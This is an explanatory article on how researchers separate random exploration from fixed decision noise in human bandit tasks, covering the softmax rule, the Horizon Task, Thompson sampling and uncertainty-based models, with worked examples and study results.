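# Random exploration and decision noise in human sequential choice

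## What is the difference between exploring and choosing with noise?

People who choose repeatedly among options they only partly know face the explore-exploit problem. They can exploit, by taking the option that looks best on the evidence so far, or explore, by taking another option that will probably bring a smaller immediate reward but may reveal something useful. The same person with the same evidence does not always pick the same option. Researchers who study random exploration ask whether some of this variability helps people learn, and how an observer could tell.

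Restaurants are such a common example of the exploration–exploitation dilemma that Morishita and Suzuki (2026) call it the "restaurant problem" in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*. Suppose a woman has moved to a new city for some months. She has eaten ten times at one restaurant and rates it 7 out of 10 on average. She has eaten once at the restaurant across the road and rated that meal a 5. Tonight she goes to the one across the road, even though it is worse by her own ratings.

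She may have walked through the wrong door by mistake because she was on the phone. Or she may be testing the restaurant, because one meal is little evidence and she has months to benefit if it turns out to be good. A third possibility is that, with so many evenings ahead, she follows her ratings less strictly than she would on her last night in town, and tonight she happened to end up across the road. In that case she was not aiming at the lesser-known place, but she still learns about it. Such choices can be hard to classify even for the person making them. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe a diner who sees the waiter arrive and suddenly hears himself ordering the fish-head soup.

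Tonight's dinner fits all of these explanations, but they predict different things about other evenings. Slips should be about as common on her last night as on her first. If she is testing, she should try places she knows little about and stop when she is about to leave. Loosened choice should also decrease before she leaves, but it should not favor places she knows little about. If the place across the road had looked better after one meal, loosened choice would sometimes have led her back to the old one, whereas testing the new place would not.

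### Bandit tasks and the cost of an exact solution

The laboratory version of the restaurant problem is the bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A participant repeatedly chooses among options, called arms. Each arm's payouts vary around an average that the participant does not know and can learn only by choosing that arm.

A participant's belief about an arm consists of an estimated value, which is the average payoff she expects from it, and an uncertainty, which is how far off she thinks that estimate might be. This uncertainty differs from the scatter of the payoffs themselves, as a model learner in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration* (Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras, 2018) illustrates. The learner starts with an estimate of 0 points for an arm and a variance of 100 around it, or a standard deviation of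 10 points. Single payoffs scatter around the arm's true average with a variance of 16. After each payoff, the learner moves its estimate towards that payoff by the fraction v / (v + 16), where v is the current variance of the belief, and then reduces v by the same fraction. The first payoff moves the estimate 86 per cent of the way and cuts the standard deviation of the belief from 10 points to 3.7. The second moves it 46 per cent of the way and cuts the standard deviation to 2.7. The payoffs scatter as widely as before, but the estimate of their average is now much less uncertain. If the learner does not choose an arm, the estimate and uncertainty for that arm stay the same.

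Choosing the arm with the lower estimated value can be right when enough choices remain to use what it reveals. Researchers call the number of remaining choices the horizon. Suppose one arm gives 6 points every time, and the other gives either 2 points every time or 8 points every time, with even odds, so its estimated value is 5. With one choice left, the sure 6 is better. With more choices left, a person can try the unknown arm once, stay if it gives 8, and return to the sure 6 if it gives 2. This plan earns an average of 5 points on the first choice and 7 on each later one, while never trying the unknown arm earns 6 per choice. The two plans tie with two choices left, but with six left, trying the unknown arm earns an average of 40 points, compared with 36 for never trying it.

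In that example, one look removed all the uncertainty. When payoffs are noisy, each look only narrows the person's belief, and she must plan for every belief she might come to hold. With two arms and ten possible payoffs, each choice can turn out in 20 ways, so a tree of six choices has 64 million paths. A computer can find the best policy for short games with few arms by merging the paths that lead to the same beliefs. But the amount of computation grows quickly, and *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* treats averaging over all possible futures as beyond any brain's ability.

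The mathematician John Gittins showed that, under certain conditions, each arm can be given a number, called its index, such that always choosing the arm with the highest index is optimal. The index is roughly the guaranteed payment per round that would be worth as much as having the arm with the right to quit it at any time, so it can be calculated for one arm at a time. According to *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit*, the choices must go on forever, and the chooser must discount later payoffs exponentially. The arms must also stay the same while nobody plays them. If payoffs drift over time, no rule of this kind is optimal in general, and *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (2007) cites a proof that computing the best policy is then PSPACE-hard, which means that no efficient method is known. Real choosers almost never meet Gittins's conditions, because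 options such as restaurants change and people don't live forever, so they have to use methods that require less computation.

### The softmax rule and what its noise parameter absorbs

To study what people do instead, researchers need a description of choice that allows for variability. The usual one is the softmax rule. For two options A and B with estimated values Q(A) and Q(B), the probability of choosing A is

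P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Q(A) − Q(B)] / σ))

where σ is the noise parameter, in the same units as the reward. When the two values are equal, the probability is one half whatever σ is. When A looks 8 points better, a person with σ = 4 chooses it 88 per cent of the time and a person with σ = 8 only 73 per cent of the time. As σ approaches zero the person always takes the better-looking option, and as it grows very large she might as well toss a coin. (Many papers write the rule with β = 1/σ, the "inverse temperature", so that a high β means low noise.) Plotted against the difference in value, the rule gives an S-shaped choice curve, and σ sets how steep it is.

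Researchers estimate σ from a participant's choices. They compute the values she should have held under some model of learning, then find the σ that makes her choices most probable. Most learning experiments fit one such number for a whole session, according to the primer *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*. In this literature, "decision noise" means that fitted number. It measures how far the choices scatter around the model's predictions, and the scatter need not come from anything random in the person. Economists have long made this explicit in their version of the rule. The textbook chapter *Discrete choice models* combines every unobserved influence on a choice into one term and treats that term as random from the researcher's point of view.

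The noise term can include the effects of lapses in attention, a preference for the left-hand button, giving recent payoffs more weight than the model does, and information seeking. For example, a participant with no randomness in her choices might add 8 points to whichever arm she knows less about and then pick the higher total. In games where the arms differ by 4 points, she always picks the lesser-known one. If that arm is ahead in half of those games and behind in the other half, an analyst who leaves information out of the model sees her choose the better-looking arm exactly half the time. In games with a 12-point difference, she always picks the better-looking arm. The softmax rule fits these choices with a moderate σ, so the analyst reports that she is moderately noisy.

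*Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* notes that a β near zero may reflect random choice, exploration, or a model that cannot capture what the participants did. Luo and colleagues make the same point about noise parameters in general, because a model with few parameters can represent only a few patterns, and any others will look like chance.

### A shift and a flattening of the choice curve

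One remedy is to give information its own place in the rule. Let A be the option the person knows less about, and add a bonus b to its value:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Q(A) − Q(B) + b] / σ))

The information bonus b is measured in points of reward. A person with b = 8 is indifferent between the two options when the lesser-known one looks 8 points worse, so the whole choice curve shifts sideways by 8 points. This shift is directed exploration, a bias towards the option that the person can learn more about. Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules in computer science also add a bonus that grows with the uncertainty about each option.

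Random exploration flattens the curve without moving the point of indifference. In the formula, σ rises when information is more useful, while b stays at zero, so no option gains an advantage from being unfamiliar. But the person chooses the worse-looking option more often and so sees more of both. Thompson sampling, in which a chooser acts on random draws from her own beliefs, is a standard way to produce this variability. The probabilities below come from the formula, with a baseline of b = 0 and σ = 4.

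| Chance of choosing the lesser-known option when it looks... | 8 points worse | equal | 8 points better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline (b = 0, σ = 4) | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Shifted curve (b = 8, σ = 4) | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Flattened curve (b = 0, σ = 8) | 27% | 50% | 73% |

When the lesser-known option looks worse, the shift and the flattening both make people choose it more often. When the two options look equally good, only the shift does. When the lesser-known option looks better, the shift still makes people choose it more often, but the flattening makes them choose it less often.

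Morishita and Suzuki use "random exploration" more loosely, for any rule under which a person sometimes takes the lower-valued option by chance. By that definition, everyone with σ above zero explores randomly all the time. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras reserve the term for the part of the randomness that responds to uncertainty, as distinct from a person's overall level of randomness. The narrower definition is more helpful here. A woman who is equally erratic on her first night in town and her last may be learning from her erratic choices, but nothing in her behaviour links the variability to the learning. A single choice curve, however flat, therefore cannot show random exploration, which takes at least two curves from situations that differ in how useful information is.

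### Why free choices hide the difference

Fitting b and σ to people's free choices in a bandit task may not show which is at work, because people who choose freely also decide what they learn about. They sensibly return to arms that have paid well and drop arms that have paid badly, which confounds reward with information. After ten free choices, for example, a participant may have played the arm that looked good eight times and the other twice, so the arm she knows less about also looks worse.

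This removes most of the evidence in the table's right-hand columns. Nearly all the observations come from situations in which the lesser-known option looks worse, where a bonus and extra noise both make people choose it more often. Suppose participants choose the lesser-known option 27 per cent of the time when it looks 8 points worse. A σ of 8 with no bonus would produce that figure, but so would a σ of 4 with a bonus of 4 points. In principle, choices at other gaps in value could distinguish the two, since at a gap of 4 points they predict 38 and 50 per cent respectively. But that requires a correct model of how the person arrived at her estimates, and many choices at small gaps. A person who tends to repeat her last choice also keeps returning to the option she knows best. In a model with no term for repetition, this looks like a dislike of uncertainty, which can cancel out a real bonus.

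Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006) ran the experiment that made the confound matter, reported in *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*. Fourteen people in a brain scanner chose repeatedly among four slot machines whose average payoffs drifted at random from trial to trial, so a machine left alone for a while might have become the best one. The researchers fitted three choice rules: softmax, softmax with a bonus for uncertainty, and epsilon-greedy, which takes the best-looking machine on most trials and any machine at random on the rest. All three used the same model of learning, which tracked each machine's estimated value and the uncertainty about it. Softmax fit much better than epsilon-greedy, so departures from the best-looking machine depended on how good the alternatives seemed. Adding the uncertainty bonus did not improve the fit, and the best-fitting bonus was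 negligible.

Taken at face value, this means that people explore only by being noisy, but 11 of the 14 participants said in interviews that they had at times tried the different machines to work out which one currently paid most. That sounds much more like testing than noise. The brain data do not settle the question either, because of how Daw and colleagues classified choices. They counted a choice as exploratory whenever the participant picked a machine other than the one their model rated highest, which gave 1,515 exploratory choices and 2,646 exploitative ones. The frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, was more active during the exploratory choices. They took this as a sign that people explore by overriding a tendency to exploit, and as a problem for theories in which one combined value includes a bonus for information. But their exploratory category includes slips, tests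 and loosened choices, as well as any choices that were exploitative by the participant's own estimates but looked exploratory because the model had those estimates wrong.

The missing bonus is weak evidence, for much the same reason. Every choice in the task was free, so the machines that people knew least about tended to be those that had last looked poor. Participants also seem to have overestimated how fast the payoffs drifted and to have given little weight to anything before the latest outcome. Someone who believes payoffs drift that fast will be about equally uncertain about every machine she has not just played, so an uncertainty bonus would barely distinguish between them. Other experiments from those years gave conflicting results on whether people direct their exploration at all. Cogliati Dezza, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning the value of information and reward over time*,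 name the confound between reward and information as a possible reason why some failed to find it. Experimenters can avoid this confound by controlling what participants see of each machine before their first free choice, so that the lesser-known machine looks better about as often as it looks worse. The Horizon Task does this, and it also varies how many choices remain.

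## How does the number of choices left separate exploration from fixed noise?

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, designed the Horizon Task to compare the same choice when participants can use what they learn from it in later choices and when they can't. Participants play a few hundred short games on a computer, each with a new pair of slot machines. The experimenters set one machine's average payoff at 40 or 60 points and the other's 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points above or below it. Individual payoffs vary around the average with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the computer rounds them to whole numbers between 1 and 100. Participants know from the instructions that one machine is always better and that the averages stay the same for the whole game, but they don't know which machine is better.

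Before a game begins, a participant can see whether it will last 5 or 10 plays, because each machine on the screen has one empty box per play. On the first four plays, a green square marks the machine she must choose. Each payoff stays on the screen, so she doesn't have to remember it. In [1 3] games, she has to play one machine once and the other three times, which leaves her more uncertain about the machine she played once. In [2 2] games, she has to play each machine twice. From the fifth play on, she chooses freely, once in a short game (horizon 1) and six times in a long game (horizon 6). Then a new pair of machines appears, and what she learned about the old pair no longer helps her.

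Researchers analyse only the first free choice. After that, what a participant has seen depends on her own choices, so reward and information become confounded again, as in the four-machine experiment by Daw and colleagues. Participants also seem to do most of their thinking at that first choice. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* (Feng and colleagues, 2021) reports that people took about 0.7 seconds over the first free choice and about 0.4 seconds over each of the three plays before it.

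The analysis compares a player's choice with the payoffs she saw, because four plays can be misleading. If the true gap between the machines is 4 points, then after two plays of each, the worse one will look better in about three games out of ten.

### Why fixed noise predicts the same choices in both horizons

Suppose that in a [2 2] game the left-hand machine has given 57 and 51 points and the right-hand one 44 and 48, so the left-hand machine is ahead by 8 points on average. The screen looks the same in short and long games except for the empty boxes. A participant may sometimes choose the right-hand machine because her finger slips, her attention wanders or she compares the averages badly. The computer mixes short and long games, so tiredness and practice affect both alike. If her noise is fixed and she chooses the left-hand machine 79 per cent of the time in short games, she should also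 choose it 79 per cent of the time in long ones.

This argument applies to anyone who ignores the number of choices left, whether or not they follow a softmax rule with a constant noise parameter. Such a person will make the same choices equally often in short and long games, apart from sampling error. She may give recent payoffs too much weight, prefer the left-hand button or dislike unfamiliar machines, but none of these habits can make her choices differ between the two unless it changes with the horizon. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on having the right model of choice, and counting choices in each horizon is enough to test it.

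The [2 2] games give the clearest test of random exploration. The participant has played each machine twice, so one more play of either would teach her the same amount. Taking the worse-looking machine only lowers her score on average, so the best plan is to take the better-looking one every time, whether she has one choice left or six. A preference for the more informative machine therefore can't explain a difference between horizons in these games.

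### The model and a worked example

To measure the differences, Wilson and colleagues fitted a version of the softmax rule with terms for information and for side:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + AΔI + B) / s))

ΔR is the average payoff the participant has seen from the left machine minus the average she has seen from the right one. ΔI is +1 if she has played the left machine once and the right one three times, −1 if the reverse, and 0 in [2 2] games. A is the information bonus, written b in the softmax formulas above, and B is any preference for the left side. The noise s corresponds to σ in those formulas. A, B and s are all in points. (Feng and colleagues report s divided by √2, which doesn't change the ratio between horizons.) The model assumes that she weighs all the payoffs she has seen equally and values each point as much as the last.

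In the [2 2] game above, ΔR is 8 and ΔI is 0. With no side preference, the participant chooses the better-looking machine 79 per cent of the time when s = 6 and 66 per cent when s = 12. If her noise doubles in this way between short and long games, she chooses the worse-looking machine in 13 more of every 100 games like this one.

In a [1 3] game where the lesser-known machine looks 8 points worse, she chooses it 21 per cent of the time with s = 6 and 34 per cent with s = 12 if there is no bonus. A bonus of A = 8 cancels the deficit, so she chooses it half the time at either noise level. Choices at this gap then can't help estimate s, and the fit has to rely on choices at other gaps. When the lesser-known machine looks 8 points better, the same bonus raises its lead to 16 points, and she chooses it 94 per cent of the time with s = 6 and 79 per cent with s = 12.

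The researchers estimate A for each participant, separately for short games (horizon 1) and long games (horizon 6). They also estimate s separately for each horizon, in [1 3] and [2 2] games. The rise in A from horizon 1 to horizon 6 measures directed exploration, and the rise in s measures random exploration.

### What participants did

The 2014 experiment tested 31 Princeton students, 30 of whom were included in the analysis. Each played 320 games, half short and half long. In long games they chose the lesser-known machine about half the time when it looked 8 points worse, so their bonus was close to the 8 points in the example. The bonus was larger in long games than in short ones for 25 of the 30 participants (t(29) = 5.05). Noise was larger in long games for 28 of the 30 (F(1, 119) = 65.97), and the increase was much the same in [1 3] and [2 2] games. If game length made no difference,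 each person's noise would be as likely to fall as to rise, and the chance of it rising for 28 or more people would be less than one in two million.

Wilson and colleagues also simulated a player that follows the best possible plan and fitted the same model to its choices. The simulated player's bonus rose with the horizon, as the participants' did, but it was smaller than theirs, and its noise was zero in both horizons. People therefore explored too much through the bonus and also added random exploration, which is not optimal for someone who can compute the best plan.

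Noise also fell during a long game as the free choices ran out. This fits the idea that variability depends on the number of choices left, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison of first choices, because by the later choices participants have seen more outcomes overall and different numbers of outcomes from each machine.

Later analyses found the same two effects. Feng and colleagues reported t(45) = 6.53 for the bonus, 7.66 for noise in [1 3] games and 5.78 for noise in [2 2] games. The typical participant's noise was a little more than twice as high in long games as in short ones. This isn't an independent replication, because the 46 participants came from two earlier data sets, one of which was the 2014 experiment. Feng and colleagues also excluded anyone with too few usable games, because their response-time model needed a lot of data.

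Luo and colleagues assembled the largest collection from earlier Horizon Task studies, again including the 2014 one. It has 1,392 participants aged 10 to 74 and 169,376 games. The bonus rose with the horizon (|t(1389)| = 15.74), and so did noise in [2 2] games (14.97) and in [1 3] games (12.25). With so many participants from several laboratories, the group-level effects are not in serious doubt.

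The size of these changes is less certain. Dividing each t value by the square root of the number of participants gives the average change relative to how much the change varies from person to person. For the bonus, this ratio is about 0.9 in the 2014 experiment and 0.4 in the pooled data. For noise, it is between 0.85 and 1.1 in the analysis by Feng and colleagues and between 0.3 and 0.4 in the pooled data. The first samples may have been unusually responsive. But participants in the pooled data played about 61 games per horizon on average, compared with 160 in 2014, so the fitted values for each person are less precise. This would make the estimated changes vary more between people and shrink the ratio, even if the average change in points were the same.

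Counts of choices give a better sense of how large the effects are. In *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, 82 people chose the machine with the lower mean in 28.8 per cent of short [2 2] games and 35.5 per cent of long ones. In [1 3] games, they chose the lesser-known machine 51.5 per cent of the time in short games and 54.9 per cent in long ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.084). The [1 3] count probably understates directed exploration because it includes games in which one machine looks 20 or 30 points better, where a bonus of a few points rarely changes the choice. Fitting the bonus makes better use of the close games.

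*Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* used a different horizon task, and its results support the same conclusion. With a long horizon, participants chose the machine with the best initial payoffs less often. They more often chose machines they had seen less of, as well as a low-value machine.

People may bring this habit to the laboratory or pick it up during the experiment. Luo and colleagues looked at only each participant's first game. The logistic model correctly predicted 88 per cent of choices in short first games and 77 per cent in long ones, so choices were already less predictable with more choices ahead. However, they tested the model on a held-out tenth of the games, which is only about 140 first games, so the 11-point gap could be partly luck.

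### Losses and the one-choice baseline

Besides serving as a contrast for the long games, the one-choice games provide a baseline for each participant. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, a drug experiment that used the task, explains that people differ in how much they like or avoid ambiguity (options whose odds they don't know) and in how variable their choices are in general. Both differences are already present with one choice left, when nothing a participant learns can help her, so researchers can subtract them.

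Suppose one participant has a bonus of +4 points for the unfamiliar machine in both short and long games. She favours that machine just as much when the information is useless, so she isn't exploring in the sense that matters here. Another participant has a bonus of −4 in short games and +4 in long ones, so she values the unfamiliar machine 8 points more in long games because she has more choices ahead. The two participants behave identically in long games, so those games alone can't distinguish them.

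The same research group used this baseline in a version of the task with losses. They recruited 39 people and excluded five who performed no better than chance. The remaining 34 each played one block of games in which the machines added points and another in which they subtracted points, where the better machine was the one that subtracted less. Both kinds of exploration appeared in both blocks. Participants chose the machine with the lower mean more often in long games than in short ones (F(1, 135) = 56.72), whether they were winning or losing points. The information bonus also rose with the horizon by about the same amount in both blocks.

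Participants chose the lesser-known machine more often overall when they were losing points. They did so even in one-choice games, so the researchers classed this preference as uncertainty seeking, meaning a liking for the uncertain machine that doesn't depend on using the information later. Without the one-choice games, it would have looked like extra exploration. The evidence for this preference is weaker than for the horizon effects, since in the plain counts it only just passed a one-sided test (p = 0.046).

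Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, seems to predict this pattern, since it describes people as avoiding uncertainty among gains and seeking it among losses. The researchers preferred another explanation, in which participants start each game with a guess about what machines pay and adjust it as they see payoffs. Suppose a participant expects 40 points from any machine. One payoff moves her estimate halfway from 40 to the average she has seen, and three payoffs move it three-quarters of the way. If both machines have paid 60 on average, she now expects 50 from the one she has played once and 55 from the one she has played three times, so the lesser-known machine looks worse to her. With losses, if she starts at −40 and both machines have averaged −60, she expects −50 and −55, so the lesser-known machine looks better.

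Prospect theory predicts that participants will seek uncertainty more as payoffs rise in both blocks, while the starting-guess account predicts that they will seek it less. They sought it less, though the evidence was clearer for losses (p = 0.020) than for gains (p = 0.072). The fitted "information bonus" in a single horizon can therefore include a participant's expectations about machines in general, which is another reason to rely on the change between horizons.

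Subtracting one imprecise estimate from another gives a result less precise than either. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave the Horizon Task to 236 people and retested 175 of them six weeks later. They measured how consistently people kept their places relative to one another across the two sessions, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. The figure was 0.300 for directed exploration and 0.105 for the drop in how strongly value influenced choice, their counterpart to the rise in noise. A researcher can therefore learn very little from a single session of this length about whether a particular person explores randomly.

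At the group level, directed exploration was as strong in the second session as in the first, but the drop in the weight on value disappeared. Of these results, this is the hardest to reconcile with the 2014 findings on random exploration. It may mean that people stop exploring randomly once they know the task. But the second session's estimate was imprecise (−0.07, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.86 to 0.71), and its interval nearly reaches the first session's estimate of 0.74, which was itself only just distinguishable from zero. Witte and colleagues' results are a good reason to run the task repeatedly with more games per person, but they don't establish that the effect fades.

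### What a change with horizon leaves open

Wilson and colleagues concluded that people can control the variability of their choices and use it to explore. The results establish that variability changes with the horizon, but not that people intend it to or that it changes because it helps them learn. A participant might take more care in a short game because she has only one choice, whereas in a long game she has five more after a poor first choice. Her choice curve would then be flatter in long games, just as it would if she had decided to try options at random.

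*Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a computer search for simple strategies that do well on the task, with a penalty for being deterministic. The search mostly found an accumulator, a program that keeps a running tally of the evidence. With many choices left, such a program can avoid the penalty by being random early on, when precision matters less. The extra variability comes from saving effort, and the program has no component whose purpose is to explore.

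Wilson and colleagues had suggested that noise plays a more purposeful role, compensating for an information bonus that people have set wrongly. This could apply to [1 3] games, where participants' bonuses were too large. But it is hard to see how it applies to [2 2] games, where there is no bonus to correct and noise rose just as much.

The horizon can also change the bonus for reasons other than how useful information is. In *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of learning* (Nussenbaum and Daw, 2024), 163 adults picked apples from pairs of trees, with either one or four free choices after four instructed ones. In half the blocks, participants also saw the apple they would have got from the other tree, so they didn't need to pick the lesser-known tree to learn about it. They still picked it more often when they had four free choices rather than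 one (p = 0.003), and this horizon effect was not reliably smaller than in blocks without this feedback (p = 0.072).

Nussenbaum and Daw suggest why this might be sensible. Participants gave the apples they only saw about three-quarters of the weight they gave the ones they picked, so they learned more from picking an apple. The people who learned best from the other tree's apples also reduced their information seeking most when they could see both trees' apples. But the researchers name two other possibilities. People may take more risks when they have more choices left, or they may use the length of the game as a simple cue to explore, without working out whether the information is useful. Either could also affect choices in the original task, where long games always make information more useful.

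Confidence ratings give some direct evidence about what people think they are doing. Solopchuk and Dayan, in *Multifaceted confidence in exploratory choice*, asked 100 online players of the Horizon Task to rate their confidence after the first free choice. Those who had picked an uncertain, worse-looking machine were more confident that it was right for their total reward than for their immediate reward. This suggests that at least some of them knew they were giving up points now to earn more later. The result supports the idea that directed exploration is intentional, but it doesn't show that people mean to make their choices more variable.

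Behaviour that changes with the horizon isn't always well adapted to it. In *The effects of time horizon and guided choices on explore-exploit decisions*, Wang, Gerken and colleagues adapted the task for rats, which ran to feeders for drops of sugar water. In the main experiment, each game guided the rat to one feeder, so that it learned how many drops that feeder gave. The other feeder gave a fixed number from 0 to 5, which the rat could discover only by going there. If the known feeder gives 3 drops, trying the other one is a mistake on average with one choice left but worth doing with six. People playing a similar game explored more when they had more choices left, but the rats explored less, which is the wrong direction. Fixed noise can't explain the rats' choices either, because they depended on the horizon.

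Human participants meet the definition of random exploration whatever the cause, because their choices become more variable when information is more useful. The logistic fit does not show how much of that added variability is random. Researchers have since studied this by giving people identical games more than once, as in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, and by replacing the logistic model with neural networks that can detect more patterns. The cause also affects what we should expect in other tasks. The Horizon Task changes how useful information is but keeps participants' uncertainty about the machines the same in short and long games. If people are only less careful when they have more choices left, their variability should depend on the number of choices and not on their uncertainty, whereas if variability serves learning,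 it should also rise when there is more to learn.

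## Does choice become more random when people are more uncertain?

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, predicts how much more variable choices become as uncertainty rises, so researchers can compare its predictions with people's choices.

### Thompson sampling with two options

Suppose a person's beliefs about the values of options A and B are normal distributions (bell curves) centred on the estimates Q(A) and Q(B), with standard deviations u(A) and u(B). Under Thompson sampling, she draws one number at random from each distribution and chooses the option with the higher number.

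The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal. Its mean is V = Q(A) − Q(B), and its variance is the sum of the two variances. Its standard deviation is the total uncertainty:

TU = √(u(A)² + u(B)²)

The probability that this difference comes out above zero is

P(A) = Φ(V / TU)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, so that Φ(0) is one half and Φ(1) is 84 per cent. The result is an S-shaped choice curve much like the softmax one, but total uncertainty now does the work of the noise parameter σ. P(A) is also the probability, according to her own beliefs, that A really is the better option.

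Say A looks 4 points better than B. If her uncertainty about each value is 3 points, TU is 4.2 and she chooses A 83 per cent of the time. If her uncertainty about each is 8 points, TU is 11.3 and she chooses A 64 per cent of the time. A softmax chooser with σ fixed at 4 chooses A 73 per cent of the time in both cases, because uncertainty doesn't appear in the softmax formula.

An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to each option's estimated reward in proportion to its uncertainty, so uncertainty can affect the choice only through the relative uncertainty, RU = u(A) − u(B). When the two uncertainties are equal, the bonuses cancel, whether both are 3 or both are 8. The rule is also deterministic, so researchers who fit it to people's choices add softmax noise of a fixed size, as in *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*. The table gives the chance of choosing the option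 with the higher estimated reward when it is 4 points ahead. The UCB column assumes a bonus of one point of reward for each point of uncertainty, and σ is 4 in both the softmax and UCB columns.

| Uncertainty about the better-looking option / the other | Fixed softmax | UCB with fixed noise | Thompson sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 / 3 | 73% | 73% | 83% |
| 8 / 8 | 73% | 73% | 64% |
| 8 / 3 | 73% | 90% | 68% |
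| 3 / 8 | 73% | 44% | 68% |

Raising both uncertainties together changes only the Thompson figure. Swapping which option is less familiar changes only the UCB figure.

Under Thompson sampling, randomness also decreases as a person learns, without any schedule for reducing it. The learner from the first section starts with an uncertainty of 10 points about each arm. After one payoff from each arm, she would choose an arm with a 4-point lead 78 per cent of the time. After five payoffs from each, she would choose an arm with the same lead 95 per cent of the time.

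This clean separation from directed exploration holds only for two arms. Suppose a person using Thompson sampling has three arms that look equally good, and she is almost certain about two of them but has an uncertainty of 8 points about the third. Her draw for the third arm is the highest about half the time, so she picks it that often and each familiar arm about a quarter of the time. If the third arm looked 1 point worse than the others, she would still pick it 45 per cent of the time, more often than either of them. For this reason, *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* doesn't count Thompson sampling as strictly random exploration when there are more than two arms.

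### Gershman's test

Gershman (2018), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, used two-armed bandits to look for the sideways shift that UCB predicts and the change in slope that Thompson sampling predicts. In one experiment, one arm's payoffs varied and the other's were always the same. In the other experiment, both arms' payoffs varied. Gershman found both changes, and the model that fit best was a hybrid of the two rules:

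P(A) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

The weight w₁ measures how strongly the difference in value affects choice regardless of uncertainty, as in softmax. A positive w₂ means the person favours the option she is less sure about. A positive w₃ means value affects her choices less as total uncertainty rises, so her choices become more random. If w₁ and w₂ are zero and w₃ is one, the formula is the Thompson rule derived above. Researchers usually keep the w₁ term even in models they call Thompson sampling.

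The genetics experiment by Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras manipulated the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Each machine was labeled "safe" or "risky". A safe machine gave the same payoff throughout the game, while a risky machine's payoffs varied around a fixed average. Participants learned from the instructions that the label did not indicate which machine paid more. When one machine is safe and the other risky, swapping their positions reverses the relative uncertainty but leaves total uncertainty unchanged, so an uncertainty bonus should shift the curve in the opposite direction. When both machines are risky, total uncertainty is higher than when both are safe, but relative uncertainty is much the same, so the curve should be flatter.

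The 116 participants each played 30 games of ten choices and chose the better machine 73 per cent of the time. Their choice curve shifted towards the risky machine (F(1, 34752) = 40.46) and was steeper with two safe machines than with two risky ones (F = 71.65). Total uncertainty didn't reliably shift the curve (p = 0.25), and relative uncertainty didn't reliably change its slope (p = 0.08).

Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras also compared models using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra terms and is lower for better models. A model with value alone scored 13,493. Adding relative uncertainty lowered the score to 12,874, and adding V/TU as well lowered it to 12,689. Both forms of exploration therefore improve the model, though relative uncertainty, the directed term, improves it more.

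A model with V/TU alone did far worse than one with value alone, at 17,262, so people don't just follow the Thompson rule. Part of the reason is probably that people still make some mistakes after trying both safe machines, when strict Thompson sampling would make none. By then the model learner is almost certain of the machines' values, and a gap of 4 points gives a V/TU of about 900.

### How much of the effect comes from certainty?

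In *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (2020), Tomov, Truong and colleagues ran the safe-and-risky task with 31 people in a brain scanner. Participants again favoured the risky machine when only one was risky (F(1, 9711) = 21.0). Their choice curve was flatter with two risky machines than with two safe ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the hybrid model, all three weights were reliably above zero: 0.166 for V, 0.175 for RU and 0.005 for V/TU.

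The ratio of the first two weights means that an extra point of uncertainty about a machine was worth about one point of reward. The third weight is harder to interpret because V/TU can be so large. In the earlier example, where one option looks 4 points better, the model with these weights predicts that people choose that option 75 per cent of the time, whether the uncertainty about each value is 3 points or 8. Strict Thompson sampling predicts 83 per cent and 64 per cent. The third term has a noticeable effect only when total uncertainty is close to zero, as it is once someone has tried two safe machines. Tomov and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that people choose more consistently when they know the values exactly, but weak evidence that their choices become steadily more random as uncertainty grows.

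Knowing a value exactly also makes it easier to keep track of. With two risky machines, a participant has to average several different payoffs, and her estimates may drift from the model learner's. Her choices would then scatter more around the model's predictions even if she always took the machine that looked better to her. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras raise this possibility and rely on the V/TU term, which follows uncertainty from choice to choice, to answer it. But V and TU both come from the model learner, so V/TU will also improve the fit if people's estimates stray furthest from the model's when TU is high.

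Tomov and colleagues also found that participants with larger weights on V/TU earned more points (r = 0.53). A larger weight also makes a person more likely to choose the better-looking machine at every level of uncertainty, which would tend to raise earnings even if exploring gained nothing, so the correlation doesn't show that random exploration helps. Their simulations are more useful for this question. With the fitted weights, simulated players who used the hybrid rule earned more than those who used UCB or Thompson sampling alone, and plain softmax players earned least.

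The scans gave some support for two separate computations. Activity in the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, tracked relative uncertainty and predicted changes in directed exploration from trial to trial. Activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, further back, tracked total uncertainty and predicted changes in random exploration. Tomov and colleagues took both locations from an earlier experiment, which makes a chance finding less likely. However, activity in the dorsolateral region was not significantly more related to total uncertainty than to relative uncertainty (p = 0.09).

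### Uncertainty without extra payoff noise

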